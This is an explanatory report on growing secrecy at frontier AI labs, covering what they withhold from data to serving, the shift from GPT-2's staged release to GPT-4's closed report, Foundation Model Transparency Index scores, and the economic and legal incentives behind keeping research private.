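# Secrecy and siloing in frontier AI research: effects on scientific progress and safety

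## What frontier labs keep secret and how the field closed

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and usually Meta. For most of the 2010s, AI researchers at large technology companies published much as academics do, writing papers about their methods and often putting the code online. Frontier labs now withhold most of their methods, data, infrastructure and internal results. The public mainly gets the finished model, usually over the internet, with a report of its test results.

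This secrecy also causes siloing, the division of research into groups that do not see each other's work. Silos can form between teams inside one company or between companies, so two labs may spend months on the same failed approach without knowing it.

### How a large model is made

Every stage of making a large language model leaves behind something that a lab can publish or keep.

To prepare training data, a lab collects text, code and images, removes duplicates and junk, and cuts the remaining text into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, treats the code for this cleaning as a separate component, which a developer can release or withhold independently of the training code. A lab can also release the dataset itself, only the mixture (the share of each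 kind of text), or a sentence of description. OpenAI disclosed more about the data for GPT-2, a text generator, than about the data for GPT-4. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2, OpenAI explained that it had gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least three "karma" points from other users. This produced 8 million pages and 40 gigabytes of text. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI disclosed only that the data was partly public and partly licensed from third parties.

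The next element is the architecture, meaning how many layers the artificial neural network has, how they connect, and how many adjustable numbers it contains. Training sets the values of these numbers, called model weights or parameters, which together make a model that someone can run or copy. Labs sometimes keep even the number of parameters secret. OpenAI disclosed it for GPT-2 (1.5 billion) but not for GPT-4. Meta reported 816 billion parameters in total, with 42 billion active at a time, in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

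In pretraining, the network predicts the next token over and over across the dataset, and an algorithm nudges the weights after each batch of guesses to make the errors smaller. The people running it have to choose hyperparameters, settings such as how large each nudge should be. The biggest runs cost too much for trial and error, so labs experiment on small models and extrapolate. For GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a curve of the form

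L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computing power used in training, L is the model's final prediction error, and c is the error that no amount of computing would remove. It fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve predicted GPT-4's final error accurately. This is one of the few pieces of engineering in the GPT-4 report, and it is a good specimen of partial disclosure. OpenAI printed the form of the equation without the fitted values of a, b and c, and it rescaled the compute axis of its graph so that GPT-4 sits at exactly 1. A reader learns that the forecast worked, and learns neither how much compute the run took nor how to make the same forecast.

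Labs also learn which ideas to skip from small runs that fail. If a lab tries forty bad ideas but publishes only what worked, its rivals can't know to skip the same forty.

After pretraining, a lab uses reinforcement learning to turn a text predictor into a model that answers questions and carries out tasks. OpenAI said it used one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, for GPT-4. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the lab trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. More recent training also relies on tasks that a program can mark, such as coding problems. The lab can keep secret the tasks, the marking scheme, the human judgements and the order in which it used them.

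Finally, the lab has to serve the model, or run it for users on many chips at once, cheaply enough to make money. Much of this work is software. Meta shipped its October 2026 model with custom kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. These ran between 1.03 and 3.95 times as fast as before, although on one AMD chip the whole system sped up by only 3%. Many labs would treat such kernels as internal infrastructure.

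Labs can also withhold evaluation results or hide the existence of a model, and neither kind of secrecy belongs to a single stage. A lab can publish every test it ran or only the flattering ones. An internal model is one that a lab uses but has not released, and outsiders can't ask for test results on a model they have never heard of.

Weights are different from algorithmic insights, the field's term for knowledge of how to train or run models better, such as a data recipe, an architecture or a training method. Someone who obtains the weights has only that one model, but the insights would help anyone with enough computers build the next one.

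### Open weights, open research, transparency and reproducibility

People use "open" for at least four different things, and a good deal of the argument about secrecy goes wrong because of it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if its data and training code stay secret. The press and AI companies often call such models "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "open-weight" as more accurate for most of them, since their developers do not release the training code or datasets. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and training records. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) gives the example of OLMo, a family of models from the American non-profit Ai2. The middle ground between the two is contested. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software,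 published a definition for AI that requires "sufficiently detailed data information" but not always the data itself.

Open research means publishing methods and findings so that others can learn from them, whether or not the model is released. Transparency means publicly disclosing facts about a model or company, such as test results, known risks or energy use, and doesn't have to include enough detail to rebuild the model. Reproducibility means that independent researchers can reach the same conclusion from the shared documentation.

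Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download the weights, run them on two desktop computers and train the model further. The announcement includes no training data or code, and doesn't describe how Meta mixed the data or what it tried and abandoned. An outside researcher could rerun Meta's benchmarks, and Meta's published report on its evaluation methodology should help. But the researcher couldn't test whether a particular training choice made the model good at coding, because that would require training it again.

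*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) argues that releasing an architecture and final weights, which it calls the norm, falls short of both transparency and reproducibility. It asks developers to also release the code for data processing, training and benchmark tests. It also says that outsiders often can't reproduce a developer's published scores, even with the weights, because the developer hasn't disclosed enough about how it got them.

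A lab can also publish most of its research while withholding the model. In February 2019 OpenAI published a technical paper on GPT-2 but did not release the full model's weights. With GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed neither the weights nor the method, but it did publish a long "system card" on the risks it had found, which is a limited form of transparency.

| Release | Weights | Training data | Training code | Account of the method |
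|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Small version only | Withheld | Withheld | Technical paper |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Bare outline |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Released under Meta's licence | None announced | None announced | None in the announcement |
| OLMo (Ai2) | Released | Released | Released | Full documentation |

### From the Transformer to GPT-4

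In 2017, researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer. Earlier language networks mostly processed a passage one word at a time. A Transformer processes all the words together and calculates how much weight each word should give to every other, which suits chips that do many calculations at once. Google shared the design freely, and OpenAI used it for GPT-2, a large Transformer. OpenAI's GPT-4 report also describes a "Transformer-style" model.

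Sharing research was part of the bargain that technology companies offered academics. The companies had spent a decade luring them with bigger salaries and a promise that they could keep publishing, according to *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024). The academics' results then flowed back to the universities.

GPT-2 was the first well-known break with open publication, and OpenAI presented it as an experiment. In February 2019 the company released a much smaller version of the model and withheld the dataset, training code and full weights because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI had written in its Charter the year before that "we expect that safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing", and that it expected sharing safety and policy research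 to become more important. It acknowledged that other groups had the skill to reproduce GPT-2, and hoped mainly to limit how many did so at first and to allow time for a discussion.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. In May 2019 it published a version with 345 million parameters, up from 117 million, and shared the two larger versions with partners who worked on security. According to OpenAI's six-month follow-up, the software company Hugging Face also decided not to release a large GPT-2 model of its own, and the academic team that built GROVER, a comparable system, held back its large versions.

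OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, with code and weights, nine months after first announcing it. In a survey by partners at Cornell, people had rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model (train it further on their own material) to produce propaganda. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not know of every threat. Others had also released larger models in the meantime.

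It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented harm, because there was no immediate release to compare it with and GPT-2 was a weak model by later standards. But how OpenAI handled the decision is worth remembering. It withheld the model, explained publicly how it had made it, gave one reason for withholding it, named a date for reviewing the policy, and eventually released the model.

The GPT-4 report of March 2023 has almost none of those features. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 was a Transformer-style model trained to predict tokens and then fine-tuned with human feedback. It gave no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing only "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It did not say which details it thought dangerous and which it thought valuable to rivals. OpenAI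 did say it planned to share more with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of transparency, and it released its evaluation software.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company's earlier openness was "wrong" because sufficiently powerful AI would be too potent to give away. Fox Business quoted the interview in *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. The same article relayed Washington Post reporting that Google had changed its rules that year to let its researchers publish AI papers only after the company had had a chance to build the findings into products. Google made the change partly because it suspected that its own papers had helped OpenAI make ChatGPT, the chatbot released in late 2022.

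By February 2024 this had become ordinary. Albergotti reported that top AI companies were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers altogether. When he asked the chief executive of one major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive "looked at me like I was crazy". Anthropic said at the time that it would publish all of its safety research but withhold findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. The article relies on interviews, many of them unattributed, and contains no count of papers. Daniel Zhang, who worked on policy at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, said in the article that large technology companies were still publishing many AI papers, but that these had become less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work.

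### DeepMind's new rules

Google DeepMind had a longer tradition of open publication than most labs, so its new restrictions drew more notice. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had tightened its rules on releasing research. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and extra bureaucracy that made papers harder to publish.

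Other outlets' accounts of the FT story brought the specific rules to a wide public. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reported that researchers now needed several approvals before they could publish, and that certain papers had to wait six months. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* described the embargo as covering content the company deemed strategic. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* gave the wait as "up to" six months and said that some papers are never published.

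ITdaily also reports that the vetting extended beyond training methods, which have obvious commercial value. DeepMind reportedly stopped papers that compared Gemini, Google's main model family, unfavourably with its competitors. In some cases it also blocked papers that revealed vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, so as not to seem hostile. If the scientists' account is right, the makers and users of widely used products sometimes didn't hear about weaknesses that both would have wanted to know about.

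DeepMind responded that it still shares a great deal of research with academics, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. These statements are compatible, since a lab can publish heavily on biology or weather forecasting and very little on its flagship language model. The details of the rules come only from the anonymous scientists, some of whom had left the company unhappy. There is better evidence for the general direction. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said on the record to Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that under commercial pressure some work "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", and called this a shame but understandable.

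A current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general ..." a remark that Xataka On repeated.

### Meta and the position in late 2026

In early 2024 Meta still made its research public and let almost anyone download its Llama language models, and Albergotti called it "the lone outlier". But Llama was never fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to its restrictive licence and the absence of training code. Meta's later retreat was therefore from open weights and fairly generous publication of papers, rather than from full openness.

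Meta retreated from open releases in April 2026 with Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs. It put the model into its own apps and offered outside access only to selected partners, in a private preview. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta said it hoped to "open-source future versions". Fortune (2026) observed that the limited access made Muse Spark more proprietary than its rivals' paid models, which any customer could use.

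Meta has since partly returned to open releases. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, which SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) called open-source. In September it launched Muse Spark 1.3, its most capable model so far. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company had not decided whether to publish that model's weights but still meant to publish those of the previous version, 1.2. Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. Meta is therefore not closed, but it seems to have moved from releasing the weights of its best models to withholding those of the newest one while it decides whether to publish them. Its licence also now limits commercial use.

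As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest models without releasing the weights. Meta and several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, release weights but generally withhold their training data. Complete releases come mostly from non-profits and universities, which do not train frontier models.

The disputes have also shifted from whether outsiders can download a model to what they can learn about it. In October, Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relayed a report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside testers may publish about their models, out of concern for trade secrets. In November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, used more than two dozen sources to report on models that the two companies have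 built but not released. In 2019, people arguing over whether they should be able to download GPT-2 already knew its size, its test scores and where its training text came from. Part of what outsiders know about these newer models comes from what insiders were willing to tell a reporter.

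## How much frontier labs disclose

Much of the evidence for growing secrecy comes from single releases and from what employees told reporters, so it shows little about how much the whole industry withholds. Since 2023 a group of researchers, mostly at Stanford, has tried to measure this with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, that people adapt to many tasks. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

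None of the index's indicators covers published papers, and only a handful cover training methods, so it measures transparency rather than open research. The 17-point fall overstates how much individual companies changed, because about two thirds of it comes from changes in which companies the researchers scored.

### How the researchers score a company

Each indicator is worth one point. For example, a company earns a point if it discloses how much computing power the final training run used, or names its five largest sources of licensed data. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and code. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release. The last 36 cover who uses the model after release, under what rules and with what effects.

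Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition. The researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, from public documents. They also had an AI agent search for the same information, to see what they had missed. The agent found extra information on an average of 13 indicators per company, mostly about use and policies, but on at most one indicator per company about data, compute and other inputs. So the low scores on training data probably don't come from a careless search.

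Two researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator, and agreed 89.4% of the time. Over a few weeks of correspondence, the companies could contest their draft scores or disclose more information, which raised the scores by 9.7 points on average. A company's score therefore partly reflects how much effort it put into dealing with the index.

Because the indicators are weighted equally, a company gets one point for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 companies do, and one point for describing its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it. Only IBM did the latter, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by four of the researchers. A company can sometimes earn a point without disclosing the information. For example, if its cloud provider holds the energy figures, the company can name the provider and explain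 that it doesn't have them.

The researchers also have ties to some of the companies they score. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer, and one author took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties and say that the partnerships did not affect the results, that the author left the project when he joined Google, and that a colleague reviewed his contributions.

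### What companies keep back

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Most frontier labs scored in between: Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Scores varied greatly by subject. The table gives the percentage of available points that companies earned on eight subjects.

| Subject | Average of all 13 | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
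|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and make-up of training data | 15 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| How much and for what people use the model | 25 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Computing power, energy and water | 26 | 0 | 11 | 22 | 0 |
| Who uses the model, and to what benefit | 29 | 29 | 29 | 14 | 14 |
| Where the training data came from | 31 | 25 | 33 | 33 | 8 |
| Risks and risk tests | 32 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Basic facts about the model, such as its size | 38 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
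| Rules on acceptable use | 69 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 60 |

Companies disclose least about training data, compute, usage and impact. They disclose much more about their rules for users, which they need to publish anyway.

The index's 34 indicators on inputs are its most useful part for learning how the labs build their models. Companies scored an average of 9.2 out of 34 on these indicators, with a median of 6. OpenAI and Anthropic scored at most 3 each. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the size or composition of their data and gave outsiders no way to inspect or replicate it. Nine named the provider of their computing power, but this is easy to disclose, and most of the nine own the machines themselves. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute the final training run took.

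Wan and colleagues also compared the compute disclosures with outside estimates from the research group Epoch AI. The developers whose models probably used the most compute disclosed the least about it. This is some of the better evidence that secrecy gets worse near the frontier, though it is a comparison across 13 companies and doesn't show why.

Of the 13 companies, only IBM and Writer gave a cost. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for searching for good hyperparameters, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for post-training and the experiments for it. The final pretraining run was a fifth of the total. If the share is similar at frontier labs, a lab that published only the compute for its final run would leave out most of the work.

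Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency mostly depends on how much a company prioritises it, since some companies disclose nearly everything and others almost nothing. This seems only partly right. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and none trains frontier models. The researchers point out that business customers have more reason to ask where the training data came from, because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on the model. IBM has shown that a company in its position can disclose nearly everything, but not how much the same disclosure would harm a lab whose data recipe is worth copying.

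Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts needed to rerun them. No company adequately disclosed train-test overlap, which is how many of the test questions (or close copies) were already in the training data. Without that figure, it's hard to tell whether a model scored well because it can solve the problems or because it had seen the answers. Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models for risks before release and published the results at launch. Only IBM's risk tests were reproducible.

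Companies disclose almost as little about usage as about training. None gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. Anthropic disclosed more than most, having published an analysis of a million conversations and research on the economic tasks that people give to Claude. Ten companies gave no figures for the energy use, carbon emissions or water use of training. Among large American technology companies, only IBM and Meta disclosed any such information. Meta estimated that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tons of greenhouse gases.

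Some of this nondisclosure is explicit policy. Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary for 27 indicators. Google acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 30, and Amazon acknowledged the same for 33. In earlier editions, companies often left such answers blank, so they have at least become clearer about what they refuse to share.

The labs also make similar choices about what to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic got the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic disclosed all but two of the items that OpenAI did. Both companies, along with Amazon, Google and Meta, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and all five finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures. They suggest that big companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank and see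 little to gain from a high one. That would explain the pattern without coordination, but it can't be tested with the index.

### Did disclosure really fall?

The average rose by 21 points in 2024 and fell by 17 in 2025. The researchers changed their methods both times, and companies are unlikely to have become more open and then more secretive that quickly.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index relied in 2023 on public information that its researchers had gathered on ten companies. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. On average, companies used these reports to disclose information for the first time on 16.6 indicators. At AI21 Labs, Writer and Aleph Alpha, such new disclosures made up roughly half of all points. Some were fairly modest, such as several companies' clarification that they did not use human labour to create training data. These were real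 disclosures, since the reports are public, but the companies made them in response to a request.

Of the companies that Stanford CRFM's researchers contacted in 2025, 30% agreed to write a report, down from 74%, according to the project's own summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and the researchers left them out of the ranking. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

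Companies that wrote their own reports scored 54 on average, and the others scored 25. Some of that gap comes from the method, since a company can disclose things that researchers would never find. But the companies that declined to write reports also seem to be less open in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as open weights or a change log. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the rest averaged 3.5.

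The researchers also rewrote the indicators for 2025. Of the 100, 55 were new, 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and 9 stayed the same. Some became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. A company that disclosed exactly as much as before could therefore lose points.

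Among the nine companies that the researchers scored in both years, the average score fell by between 5 and 6 points, from about 55 to 49. Most of the rest of the headline fall comes from the four companies scored for the first time, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5. The paper lists six companies as having fallen: Amazon (−2), Anthropic (−5), Google (−6), OpenAI (−14), Meta (−29) and Mistral (−37). Their average fall of 15.5 points is close to the headline figure, but the list leaves out IBM, which rose by 31, Writer, which rose by 16, and AI21 Labs, which fell by less than ten.

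| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |

The frontier labs did worse than the nine companies as a group. The scores of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI fell by an average of 13.5 points between 2024 and 2025, and Meta accounts for more than half of the combined drop. Over the full two years, though, Anthropic gained 10 points and Google gained 1, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta lost 23.

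None of this removes the effect of the new indicators. The best test would be to total each company's marks on the nine indicators that never changed. Wan and colleagues compared disclosures over time but reported examples instead of a total. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it disclosed no provider. AI21 Labs gave its dataset's size as 1.2 trillion tokens, then stopped giving a figure. OpenAI once described in some detail how it detects and bans users who break its rules, but the equivalent document for its o3 model has much less on the subject.

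Other examples of declining disclosure are weaker. Meta previously disclosed that it trained on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4, it disclosed the type of chip and the total chip time (7.38 million hours), but not the number of chips. This counts as a regression in the index, though total chip time is arguably more useful for estimating compute.

Evidence other than the scores suggests that Meta's decline in disclosure is real. Stanford HAI noted that Meta published a detailed technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. Google published a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, but so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

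The falls at Meta, Mistral and OpenAI are probably too large for the new indicators alone to explain, and the loss of specific disclosures is further evidence that these companies became less transparent. The falls at Amazon, Anthropic and Google are small enough that the new indicators could explain them entirely. Anthropic's fall is also harder to interpret because the company wrote its own report in 2024, while the researchers wrote the 2025 one.

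These scores are also getting old, since the latest edition, from 2025, covers the flagship models of May 2025, such as Claude 4, o3 and Llama 4. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026. Wan and colleagues expected this to raise scores on training data, the subject companies had been most secretive about in every edition.

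### Open weights and low scores

Five of the 13 companies had released the weights of their flagship models, and they averaged 50 points, against 35 for the eight that had not. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for all of that advantage. DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26), three of the best-known open-weight developers, all scored below the average for the closed companies.

It would be a mistake to conclude that DeepSeek is more secretive than OpenAI about how it builds models. The two have similar totals, 32 and 35, for nearly opposite reasons. DeepSeek earned 75% of the points for information about the model and 44% of those for compute, including the hardware and the length of the training run. OpenAI earned nothing on either. DeepSeek lost its points on what happens after release, where it disclosed nothing about usage, impact or monitoring. OpenAI did fairly well there. A researcher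 who wants to understand how to train a model can learn more from DeepSeek, while a customer who wants to know how the company handles misuse would be better off with OpenAI. (The researchers also caution that English-language searches may have missed some Chinese disclosures, although a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of checks.)

Most open-weight releases still don't include their training data. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. The problem also affects leading models. Mozilla reported that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on a widely used capability index were closed, while those ranked fifth to eighth all had open weights.

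A company's openness can also vary a lot between its models, and an index that scores only flagships misses this. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, graded 39 models from 13 providers on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU's AI Act calls for. The average score was 26.9 out of 42, or 64%. Apertus 70B, which the Swiss AI initiative designed with the Act in mind, scored highest, with 38. OpenAI's two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, scored 31 each, or 74%, and tied for third place with models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI's closed flagship scored 35% in the Stanford index. The questions differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but a ranking based on GPT-OSS would make OpenAI look like one of the more open companies.

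## Commercial reasons for secrecy

OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4. The competitive reason is easier to analyse because economists have long studied why companies keep some useful discoveries secret and give others away.

### Why knowledge is hard to sell

Any number of people can use a piece of knowledge at once. If one lab finds a better way to filter training data, a second lab can adopt the method without taking it away from the first, and copying usually costs far less than discovery did. Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that once a discovery exists, society does best if everyone can use it for free, but that a company has little reason to pay for research if it expects the results to be free to everyone.

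Suppose a method costs $10 million to find and would save each of five labs $4 million. The total saving is $20 million, so the method is worth finding. But the lab that finds it saves only $4 million, and so loses $6 million unless the other four pay for their benefit, which economists call a spillover. Arrow noted that selling the method is also difficult, because a buyer can't judge what an idea is worth without hearing it, and after hearing it no longer needs to pay. He concluded that private companies would spend too little on research, especially basic research, and that governments or other bodies that don't need a profit should fund some of it.

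Albergotti gives the example of IBM, which came up with a simpler kind of processor in 1975 but set it aside because the company had no business use for it. Berkeley researchers later developed the idea with government money, and processors of this type now run almost every smartphone.

Universities avoid Arrow's problem by rewarding something other than sales. In *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), Partha Dasgupta and Paul David described open science as a system that rewards whoever announces a result first. Scientists have to publish to earn recognition from their peers, which leads to jobs, grants and prizes. In industry the reward is profit, which often depends on stopping others from using the result. Dasgupta and David thought these different rules distinguished academic from industrial research more than any difference in method or subject did. A scientist could have good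 reason to publish a result at a university but hide the same result at a company. Academics also hide results while they are competing to be first, but they eventually have to publish them to get the credit.

AI research in the 2010s combined company salaries with academic-style publication. This worked as long as the results weren't worth much to a competitor.

### Patents and trade secrets

A patent is the usual legal answer to Arrow's problem. The inventor explains publicly how the invention works and in return gets a temporary right to stop others from using it. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

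| | Patent | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner reveals | Enough for a skilled reader to repeat the invention | Nothing |
| How long protection lasts | Generally 20 years from filing | Until the secret gets out |
| If a rival has the same idea independently | The owner can usually still sue | The owner has no claim |
| If a rival works it out from the product | The owner can still sue | The owner generally has no claim |
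| What the owner has to do | Apply, pay fees and find infringers | Limit access and bind staff to confidentiality |

Training methods are hard to patent in the United States. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court held that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it patentable, and much of machine learning is mathematics run on ordinary computers. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that applying standard machine learning to a new kind of data isn't enough for a patent either. Some training methods may still qualify. Later in 2025, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, a patent office panel that included the office's director threw out a rejection of a DeepMind application for a way to train a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones.

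Enforcing a patent on a training method is probably the bigger obstacle. A company that suspects a rival of copying a machine part can buy the machine and take it apart. But a training method runs inside the rival's data centre, and the finished weights may show little trace of details such as the order in which the rival used its data. A patent owner can demand records during a lawsuit, but needs some grounds for suspicion to start one. A US patent also doesn't cover a training run in China. The patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, sometimes before deciding whether to grant them, so a lab that sought a patent on its data recipe would reveal it to everyone in exchange for a right it could rarely use.

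Trade secret law also affects how labs organise themselves. To have a case in court, a lab must show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret, such as restricting who can read which files. Its claim is weaker if every employee can see everything. The law therefore gives companies a reason to build internal silos and to control what outside evaluators publish. None of this stops a rival from making the same discovery independently, and it does little to stop departing employees from using what they remember.

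The Transformer is the best-known example of a discovery that its owner couldn't charge for. Google applied for patents on parts of the design and received the first US patent in 2019, but has reportedly never collected anything from them. It had also released code for the Transformer under the Apache 2.0 licence, which includes permission to use the patents that the code needs. Suing would probably have brought countersuits from companies with large patent collections. Other companies built businesses on the design. Josh Albrecht, the technology chief of the start-up Imbue, told Albergotti that most of the largest AI companies were "really building off stuff that was developed at Google or in academia".

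Google may not have done better by keeping the Transformer secret. The attention mechanism at its centre had already been published, so someone else might have found the design soon afterwards. Google uses Transformers throughout its products and has gained from other people's improvements to them. In 2021, for example, researchers at the Chinese company Zhuiyi published a better way to represent word order, which Google uses in its Gemma models.

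### Why companies published anyway

AI companies probably published their research mainly to recruit academics, who expected to publish. Some scientists will even accept a lower salary to be able to do so. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that employers who let them publish offered less money. Papers also help researchers change jobs, because other employers can read their work. This makes publishing more attractive to staff than to the company, whose rivals can use the papers to identify its best researchers.

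A research company also has to understand other people's work. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that a company can recognise and use outside discoveries only if it already has related knowledge, which it builds partly through its own research. Researchers who publish also referee papers, hear about results early and find collaborators. A lab that doesn't publish can still read everything that others publish, but it misses some of these opportunities.

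Other companies publish because they make their money from products that complement the research. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so good free models increase demand for them. It released a flagship open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, in 2026, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument for Meta's Llama models in 2024, writing that Meta didn't rely on selling access to models for its income. OpenAI and Anthropic are much less able to do this because they mainly sell access to their models.

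Publishing has smaller commercial uses too. It shows customers and investors that a company is good at research, and it stops anyone else from patenting the same method later, since a patent has to cover something new.

### A game with two labs

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates how these incentives can lead to secrecy even when everyone would be better off with openness.

Two labs each have one finding and decide whether to publish it without knowing what the other will do. A finding is worth 10 to the lab that made it. Publishing reduces that value by 4, because the lab loses some of its lead, but adds 1 by making recruitment easier. The rival gains 6 from reading the paper. If both publish, each gets 10 − 4 + 1 + 6 = 13. The table lists Lab A's payoff first.

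| | Lab B publishes | Lab B hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A publishes** | 13, 13 | 7, 16 |
| **Lab A hides** | 16, 7 | 10, 10 |

If B publishes, A gets 16 by hiding and 13 by publishing. If B hides, A gets 10 by hiding and 7 by publishing. Hiding is worth 3 more to A in both cases, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both hide and get 10 each, although they would get 13 each if both published.

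If publishing brings 5 in recruitment instead of 1, both labs publish out of self-interest, because each does better by publishing whatever the other does. A lab gets 17 by publishing and 16 by hiding its work if the other lab publishes, and 11 by publishing and 10 by hiding its work if the other lab hides its own.

More generally, let c be a lab's loss from giving up its lead, r its recruitment benefit from publishing, and g the rival's gain. Publishing changes the lab's own payoff by r − c, whatever the rival does, so the lab publishes when r > c. But both labs are better off if both publish than if both hide whenever r + g > c. The lab's decision doesn't depend on g because the rival receives it, which is the spillover Arrow described.

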